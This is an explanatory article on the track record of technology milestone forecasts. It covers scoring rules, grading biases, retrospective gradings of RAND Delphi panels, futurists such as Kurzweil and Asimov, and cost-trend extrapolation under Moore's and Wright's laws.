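# How accurately markets, tournaments, surveys and trend lines have forecast technology milestones

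## What a milestone forecast is and how its accuracy is scored

A milestone forecast is a prediction of whether or when a defined technical or scientific result will happen, such as "A crewed mission will land on Mars by 2040." It is a type of technology forecasting, which the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines broadly enough to include the invention, timing, performance and spread of any useful machine, material or process. Technology forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, reported the results of asking experts which scientific breakthroughs they thought both urgent and feasible within fifty years. That period and the deadlines of many later forecasts have passed,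 so much of the record can now be graded.

Scoring a forecast starts with resolution, which means judging the outcome against the question's written criteria. The lead time is the time from when a forecast is made to when it is resolved. For example, a forecast made in July 2022 and resolved in July 2025 has a lead time of three years.

### Where forecasts come from

An expert survey is the simplest source of forecasts. A researcher asks people who work in a field for probabilities or dates, usually once, and reports the median and the spread. A Delphi panel questions its experts over several rounds. They answer a questionnaire and give reasons, the organisers send round an anonymous summary, and each expert may then revise their answers. RAND developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s because a forceful member of an open meeting can sway the others. Some critics think the push towards consensus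 suppresses useful dissent.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score their accuracy. People with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, are called superforecasters. Studies often compare them with domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a $1 contract selling for 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post and update forecasts, somewhat resembles both a survey and a tournament, and publishes a combined median.

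A forecaster can extrapolate without a panel by measuring a trend and extending it into the future. People have done this for decades with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. It works as long as the forces behind the trend keep operating.

### Whether, when and how much

A forecast of whether a milestone will happen by a stated date is a single probability. A forecast of when it will happen spreads probability over possible dates. A forecast of what value a measure will have spreads probability over possible values, such as the cost of a solar panel in 2030 or the best AI score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems.

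A full forecast of when a milestone will happen also gives the probability that it will happen by any particular deadline. Someone who gives 20% by 2027, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2040 has made three yes-or-no forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast, however, does not give the probabilities for other deadlines. A forecaster can also do well on one question and badly on the other. If someone gives 90% by 2035, with a median date of 2032, and the event happens in 2026, the yes-or-no forecast was excellent but the median was six years too late.

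Thresholds cause a similar problem in forecasts of quantities. A forecaster who expects a benchmark score of 78%, with a narrow range of uncertainty, will put a low probability on a score above 80%. If the result is 81%, the yes-or-no forecast will score badly even though the numerical estimate was off by only three percentage points.

### Scoring a probability

Meteorologists had been arguing for half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem for the US Weather Bureau. The rule that now carries Brier's name, in its simplest form, is

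Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, total confidence in the wrong answer earns 1, and 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score uses only the probability q that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(q)

In this negative form lower is again better, though some platforms drop the minus sign and treat higher as better. This score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's score by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by about 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which is why Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

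Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe (Waghmare and Ziegel 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability given to what happened, with higher better, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, would score 0.72 on average, while an insincere 5% would score 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer has the better average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so propriety alone does not identify one best rule.

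According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Log score, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log score, event does not happen |
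|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored far better than either group's. Yet the table is weak evidence that either group forecasts badly. An event with a true 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, and a forecaster who gives exactly that chance scores 0.955 each time it does. Over many such questions, the same forecaster averages about 0.02. The medal is also only modest evidence for the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. The log scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 3.7, so the medal was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast.

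Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence against a forecaster than one miss, but weaker than a simple count suggests. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI progress events a 10% chance, and four of them happen. If the events were independent and the probabilities correct, four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the result would be strong evidence against the forecasts. But a single driver, such as a jump in general AI ability, may make all ten events more likely at once. In the extreme case, where the events always happen together, all ten would happen 10% of the time. When the events share a driver, the misses are mostly evidence against the forecaster's view of that driver. Such misses are still useful for judging forecasts of AI timelines, because that view is what we want to test.

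Evidence about forecasters' accuracy is stronger when it covers several separate periods. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that forecasters' predictions missed on two AI benchmarks, the mathematics test MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU, in two successive years. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend testing over several disjoint periods, because the winner of a single contest may just have made one big bet that turned out right. Before the 2024 US election, for example, a contestant could have treated one candidate's victory as certain and adjusted every political forecast to match. That strategy would have had roughly a 50% chance of finishing first, ahead of contestants who expressed their uncertainty more honestly.

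### Scoring a date or a quantity

The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can both evaluate a forecast that spreads probability over a range of dates or values. The log score depends only on the height of the probability curve at the actual outcome, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability was close to that outcome or far from it. CRPS uses the whole curve. For every possible cut-off date, the forecast implies a probability that the event will have happened by then, and CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities along the scale.

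If a forecaster names a single year with certainty, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 2028 for an event in 2032 scores 4 years. A forecast that splits the probability evenly between 2028 and 2032 scores 1 year, because for the four years before the event it gave a 50% probability that the event had already happened, and (0.5)² × 4 = 1. Analysts often rescale the range of permitted dates to run from 0 to 1, which turns the sum into an average and puts the scores on the same 0-to-1 scale as Brier scores.

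### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives twenty events a 10% chance each could easily see anywhere from none to four of them happen.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast looks worse calibrated on this one conclave, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%, but it is more informative.

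Judging a score requires a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. The usual baseline is to always say 50% for yes-or-no questions, and to spread probability evenly over the permitted range for dates and quantities. On rare events, the 50% rule is far too easy to beat. If events of some kind happen 5% of the time, a person who always says 5% earns an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about a fifth of what the 50% rule earns, with no insight into any particular case. For slow-moving quantities, better baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or variables whose trends persisted.

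### Why track records mislead

Even a perfect forecaster's expected score depends on the questions. Someone who knows that an event has probability b, and says so, scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a 1% event. Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for its community's forecasts on 64 AI questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported 0.081 for superforecasters on a different set. These scores alone can't rank the two groups, because the superforecasters may have been better or their questions may have been easier. Lead time also matters, because a forecast made the day before resolution will usually score very well. The scale can also differ. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which a 50% forecast of a yes-or-no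 event scores 0.5.

Averaging scores across different kinds of questions can reward the wrong skill. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better average of about 0.10. This ranking is awkward for technology milestones, because people often most want to hear about the rare, early breakthrough.

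People who choose their own questions can improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, that means skipping everything between 20% and 80%. Organisers can partly correct for this by comparing people only on questions that all of them answered. They can also score each person against others on the same question, as Metaculus does with its peer score, though the result then depends on who else answered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a third adjustment, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

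A forecasting record also depends on which questions are asked. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test built on simulated worlds, works out an extreme case in which the question setter picks questions so that their true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows how often such events happen in general, but not how the setter picked them, scores worse than a constant forecast of 50% unless the general rate is 50%. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, according to its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. This probably tilts the record towards published scores and counts, and away from broad claims about what a technology can do.

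Broad claims are hard to settle. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Precise wording can also produce misleading scores. One Metaculus question on AI required publication in a journal. Dillon found in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* that developers had met the technical conditions without submitting the work to a journal, so forecasters who were right about the technology lost points.

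Early closing is the distortion that affects milestone forecasts most directly. A question such as "will it happen by 2036?" can resolve "yes" on any day but can resolve "no" only at the end. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 independent milestones a 30% chance of happening within ten years, at a steady rate. After two years, about seven will have happened and none can have resolved "no". If only the resolved questions are scored, the forecasters will look far too cautious, because they gave 30% to seven events that all happened.

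Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, confirmed the effect by simulating a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann also analyzed 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 resolved events. Only 35 of the events were scheduled to resolve after the day the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Analysts can avoid this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if its answer is already clear. If forecasters gave a full probability distribution over dates, analysts can instead score the part that covers dates that have already passed.

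On a small set of long-dated questions, the bias from scoring only resolved questions can outweigh everything else. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions asking when some AI development would occur. Of the five developments that the community had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by the time of the analysis, only two had, although one of the other three perhaps should have counted. On that small sample, the forecasters had if anything expected too much too soon. The seven resolved questions alone would have looked like strong evidence that forecasters underrated AI progress, because six of them resolved earlier than the community expected.

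## Expert panels and futurists from the 1960s to the 1990s, graded afterwards

Forecasts from the 1960s avoid the problem of early closing, because nearly all their deadlines have passed. But hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, and many worded their predictions so loosely that graders decades later had to guess what they meant. The graders' results range from under 20% correct to over 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they graded.

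### RAND's Delphi panels

The first published Delphi study was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Its panels of experts gave dates for future developments in subjects such as automation, population and weapons. One panel also had to forecast how many people would be alive in 2000. Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, later described the procedure as a series of four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967).

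1. Each expert sends in a number, without knowing who else is on the panel.
2. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which is the span that holds the middle half of the answers, and send both to everyone. Experts may change their answers. Those who stay outside the range give a reason.
3. The organisers send out the new range with an unsigned summary of the reasons. Experts answer again, and those still outside the range explain why the opposing arguments failed to persuade them.
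4. The organisers pass these replies round and collect final answers. The median of the final answers becomes the panel's forecast.

The 1964 panels often produced a range of dates, such as 1972 to 1988 for reliable weather forecasts. Such a range shows only how far the experts disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. If every expert had named 1980 while privately thinking the true date could be twenty years either way, the range would have had no width.

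Answers usually converge over the rounds, though on a few questions they settle around two rival values. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the organisers show the experts the median after each round and this pulls their answers towards it. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong found that experts who reach a joint judgement forecast markedly worse than a plain average of separate answers. That favours anonymity over an open meeting, but it does not show whether the feedback rounds improve on the average.

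The 1964 forecasts did badly. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of them for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and counted 11 successes, or 18%. A single-year forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side, so a ten-year forecast could be three years off. A range forecast succeeded only if the event fell inside the range, which is a strict rule for a Delphi panel. Even if the spread of expert opinion had matched the real uncertainty perfectly, an interquartile range would have caught only about half of the events, though 18% is still far below that.

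Mullins's sample contains 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from the 1964 study. Only 19 of the events had happened when Mullins checked, and those came on average about six years earlier than forecast. The experts were therefore too optimistic about whether events would happen and, for those that did, too pessimistic about when. Some events may seem early only because of how the forecasts were worded. For example, the 1964 panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. In such cases, Mullins's team assumed they were probably misreading the forecast.

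Organisations have since used Delphi thousands of times, and Japan has based its national technology surveys on it since 1971.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds marked each one. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that came true, a 2 to a good prediction that came true, a 3 to one that had not yet come true, a 4 to one that was simply wrong, and a 5 when they could not see what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the predictions averaged 2 or lower, which counted as a pass.

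This pass mark was strict on ordinary predictions. If seven judges gave a 2 and the eighth gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the prediction failed. A bolder prediction could still pass with one 3 if another judge gave it a 1.

Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communications passed, but fewer than half did in each of the other fields. The judges' highest-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellite, laser and "light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. They rated human hibernation for months or years lowest, followed by the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

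A 45% hit rate on bold predictions could be respectable, depending on how confident the forecasters were. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) inferred their confidence from two remarks in the book. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible case for the great likelihood of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They also said they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, on a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each item on the first list a probability above 83%.

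On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were very overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be about 0.45, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser allows for a milder reading, in which they meant only that most of the items had a "great likelihood" of between 65% and 90%, which would still make them overconfident, but less so. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and they never quite gave a probability, so it is hard to hold them to one.

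### Military technology for 2020

The most favourable grading of forecasts from this period comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 1990s forecasts about warfare in 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, an Army study and a thriller by a serving intelligence officer. They dropped vague statements and removed caveats, which left 81 claims of the form "technology X will be available by 2020".

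Ten senior Army scientists scored the claims from 0 to 1, with partial credit for claims that were partly right. Each claim got at least four independent scores. Where the scores differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving more weight to the assessors who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. The 38 claims about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Claims about weapons that fire directly at visible targets averaged only 0.50.

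These figures are far higher than Mullins's 18%, but Kott and Perconti asked a much easier question. They counted a claim as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. The technology didn't have to be widely adopted, and its date didn't matter, so a system that went on sale a year after the forecast counted as much as one that arrived in 2019. Someone planning research may reasonably care most about whether a technology will be possible, and Kott and Perconti defend the rule on those grounds, because adoption also depends on wars and budgets. But the 0.76 doesn't measure how well the forecasters judged dates.

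Kott and Perconti themselves note a more serious gap, that nobody counted the important technologies the forecasters missed. A missed technology could hurt a military planner as much as a false alarm. Forecasters can also score well on this test by predicting only modest extensions of existing weapons.

They compare their result with that of a 1981 Delphi panel, whose experts considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over thirty years. The experts predicted that nine would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13, or 72%. Because the panel also predicted what would not happen, this small study's score can be compared with guessing, which is not possible for most of the other studies. Someone tossing a coin for each development would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time.

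### Kurzweil, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later reviewed the 2009 list himself and claimed that 127 of 147 predictions were correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 list into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers gave 42% of their marks as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, which a colleague recruited separately, gave 30% and 57%.

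The number of predictions depends on how a grader divides the text. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two predictions, and at least one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only bold claim failed. Dividing the text can also lower a forecaster's score. If four statements all depend on one development that never arrives, a grader who separates them records four failures where Kurzweil might count one.

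Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, with 34 volunteers marking 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the results were much worse. About half of all the marks were "false", and only 12% were "true". Even the 12% overstates Kurzweil's accuracy, because it is a share of marks and not of predictions. Only three of the 105 predictions had an average mark closer to "true" than to "weakly true". The two best were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political issue. All the volunteers agreed that five predictions were false, all of them about lifelike virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes.

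Some defenders think Kurzweil was right about the developments and merely early, which may be true for part of the list. Most of the predictions describe changes that would be permanent once made, so their score can only rise with time. But the length of the delay matters to anyone using the dates, because a ten-year delay on a ten-year forecast doubles the wait.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters who, unlike Kurzweil, had become famous for something other than predictions. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and marked each as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous (including near misses). *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead and excludes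 ambiguous ones from the share correct. The last column below includes them in the total but does not count them as correct.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, ambiguous left out | Share correct, ambiguous counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

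How ambiguous predictions are counted matters more in the subsets that look most impressive. On predictions only about what technology could do, Asimov scores 73% by Karnofsky's method and 48% if ambiguous predictions count as misses. Neither method is obviously correct, because Arb's ambiguous category includes both unclear predictions, which are not failures, and near misses, which are.

Readers have disputed some marks as too harsh and others as too generous. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked this wrong because the surrounding passage describes old people retiring to the Moon, which it took to mean mass travel. A reader objected that spaceflight began within a decade. The same reader also objected to a mark in Heinlein's favour, for predicting that a giant radar net and an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb agreed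 to change it to ambiguous. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions, so the record is almost useless for judging timing.

Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and that the overall record gives no reason to dismiss careful forecasts about advanced AI. He concedes that no clear benchmark separates "fine" from "bad", and that others might read the same list differently. Arb rated how difficult each prediction was, but its markers did so decades later, knowing what had happened. It's very hard to know now how surprising a pocket phone with a screen for reading documents would have sounded in 1964.

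### Pooled studies: method, lead time and field

To compare forecasting methods, which grading a single book or author can't do, researchers have pooled forecasts from many documents and coded each one by method, lead time and topic. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) did this for about 300 technology forecasts, using the same 30% window for success that Mullins later adopted. Of the nine attributes coded, only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

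Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and forecasts further ahead only 14%. The success rate fell this steeply even though longer forecasts were allowed more error. A five-year forecast had to land within a year and a half of the event, and a twenty-year forecast within six years. The study has little evidence on very long lead times, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

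Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates, while expert panels made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible because an expert may know that nothing in physics or engineering prevents a device from being built, without having any good way to tell whether it is five years away or fifteen. A trend line gives a date directly, but only for what the trend measures.

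Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, then ran a larger one on forecasts at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents that covered technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. They included the RAND study, Kahn and Wiener's book, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA reports and several from the United Nations. One only cited other people's forecasts, which left 16. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and rejected eight as unusable. They looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when each event had happened, but accepted one where a single body was the authority. They could determine the outcome of 435 forecasts. Mullins then dropped 12 with errors of more than 23 years. All 12 were failures, so dropping them slightly favours the forecasters.

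The table shows results for the five methods with a reasonable number of forecasts. The share of forecasts that had happened at all is one of Mullins's counts divided by another.

| Method | Forecasts | Event came within the window | Event had happened at all | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
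| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

In this sample, experts were the worst at predicting both whether events would happen and when. That fits the finding that trends beat experts on timing, but conflicts with the finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. However, the table compares documents at least as much as it compares methods. All but one of the expert forecasts Mullins settled came from the 1964 RAND study, whose panels had to name dates for breakthroughs that might never come. Over half of the quantitative forecasts concerned the growth of urban and rural populations, and a growing city will almost certainly pass a given size eventually.

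Quantitative trend analysis also owes much of its lead to NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right. The other quantitative trend documents got 19 of 50 right, or 38%, the same rate as models. The lead might therefore come from the method, from space technology being easier to forecast, or from one unusually good team at NASA, and Mullins's data can't separate these explanations.

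Mullins also compared each method with random guessing. A guesser who picks a lead time anywhere from 1 to 36 years, for an event that could fall anywhere in a 59-year span, succeeds 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that all the methods beat guessing. The test does not support this for expert opinion, because it only checked whether each method did significantly worse than 21%. The experts' 17% was not significantly worse, but that does not show they did better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios did beat guessing by more than luck could easily explain, but random guessing is a weak benchmark because it uses no knowledge of the subject.

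Unlike in the earlier study, lead time made little difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The sharp drop that Fye and colleagues found was between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones, and Mullins had none shorter than ten, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They still differ on longer lead times, where Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14% and Mullins about 35%, possibly because the mix of subjects differed. Since the window for counting a forecast as a success grows with the lead time, a flat success rate also means that the typical error in years was growing. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as the rest, and economic forecasts were clearly worst at 18%.

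Mullins then looked for any combination of method, lead time, subject and origin that could predict a forecast's accuracy, and found none. But a model had to explain 80% of the variation to count, and few models of human forecasting would do that even if these attributes mattered.

Both studies report that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. For Mullins's sample, this is true only of events that happened, because an event without a date has no error in years. That leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts (44%). Some of those were numerical forecasts that came out differently. But if a forecaster expected a technology by 1990 and it still does not exist, the forecast was too optimistic but isn't counted. The finding that forecasters had no bias towards early dates is therefore much weaker than it sounds, especially for new technologies.

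### What a hit rate leaves out

Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study hoping to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, and came away disappointed. He argues in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) that we can learn very little from past exercises, for reasons that apply to nearly every result above, including the favourable ones.

Imprecise wording is the most obvious problem in grading. The RAND panels expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Graders can drop such statements, as Kott and Perconti did before they began, but then they are grading a selected sample. Mullins's team kept nearly all the forecasts but could not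 settle 43% of them, often for lack of records, and nobody knows whether the settled ones were typical.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, so a grader could fairly call the forecast a failure as written, or an error of under 3%. The concentration passed 380 about five years later, so a grader who allows timing errors of up to 30% of the forecast's 28-year span could fairly call it a success.

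Because these forecasts lacked probabilities, their calibration can't be judged. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if the predictions were meant as 50% bets, but badly overconfident if they were meant as near-certainties. Kott and Perconti made the problem worse by cutting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned tentative suggestions into flat predictions. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to confuse whether futurists were overconfident with whether their predictions were worth reading. Past futurists may have been overconfident and still have made interesting predictions that came true 40–50% of the time, and a reader who knows this can discount their confidence. That is a reasonable defence of reading futurists, but only if the predictions were hard to make.

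Without a baseline, grading a list cannot show whether the forecaster could tell a likely technology from an unlikely one, because nearly all the lists contain only things the forecaster expected to happen. Someone in the 1990s who knew nothing about military technology and said "yes" to all 81 of Kott and Perconti's claims would have scored the same 0.76. That figure measures how often this kind of claim comes true. To test the forecaster's judgment, a grader also needs the forecaster's "no" answers, as in the 1981 mental health panel, or a ranking of possibilities by likelihood. Kahn and Wiener's second list, of 25 less likely possibilities, would allow such a test. If a much smaller share of those came true than the 45% on the main list, that would be good evidence of skill.

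Selection bias is another concern, because some forecasts may be famous partly for having aged well. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing authors known for their fiction. The precaution is sensible but incomplete, since science fiction that badly misjudged the future might have been less likely to become a classic.

Muehlhauser adds that most of these forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Few of the exercises included any plan to check the answers, and the people who made or funded the best-known ones never checked them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts' political forecasts avoided most of these faults by asking precise questions with fixed answer options and planning to score the answers. But when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. The old technology forecasts reach much further ahead, which is why people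 keep returning to them despite their defects.

### Why computing forecasts did best

Forecasts about computing and information technologies were much more accurate than others in both Albright's grading and Kott and Perconti's, and in the latter the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. These studies used different forecasts, judges and definitions of success, so a quirk of grading is unlikely to have produced the result each time.

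Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communications already showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost. Cheaper components make new applications affordable. These attract more users and inventors, whose spending and ideas lower costs further. A forecaster could notice that computers were getting cheaper every year and ask what businesses would do if that continued, without foreseeing any particular invention. Human hibernation had no such trend, so a forecaster could only guess whether and when someone would achieve it.

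How the forecasts were graded may explain part of the gap. "Pervasive business use of computers" is broad enough that many outcomes would satisfy it. Information technologies may also pass Kott and Perconti's test more easily, because a working experimental system is cheaper to build with software and sensors than with armour and guns. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap far from obvious.

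A steady trend also helps with some predictions much more than with others. The futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how far the cost of phone lines would fall, but wrongly inferred that each home would have many lines, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. Kurzweil, who relied on exponential trends in computing more than anyone else here, did badly on the 2019 list. He predicted that computers would use carbon nanotube circuits by then, but silicon remained standard. His software predictions came closer. Practical speech recognition and translation of ordinary conversation arrived, though only in the last few years before the deadline.

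## Extrapolating cost and performance trends, 1965 to 2021

The forecasters of 1967 could reason from the steadily falling cost of computing. Other technologies have followed similar trends, and two simple rules describe most of them.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use the name "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

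cost after t years = cost now × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so −0.10 means cost falls by just under 10% a year. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. The rule also works for performance, with a positive μ. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists improvement rates for 28 kinds of technology, ranging from 3% to 65% a year.

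The older rule comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^ω

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels, a 23% fall in cost per doubling.

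The rule based on time and the rule based on production give the same forecast when output grows at a steady rate. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cumulative output of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years. A 23% fall in cost with each doubling is therefore about 11% a year, the same rate that Moore's law gives for these data. The innovation theorist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

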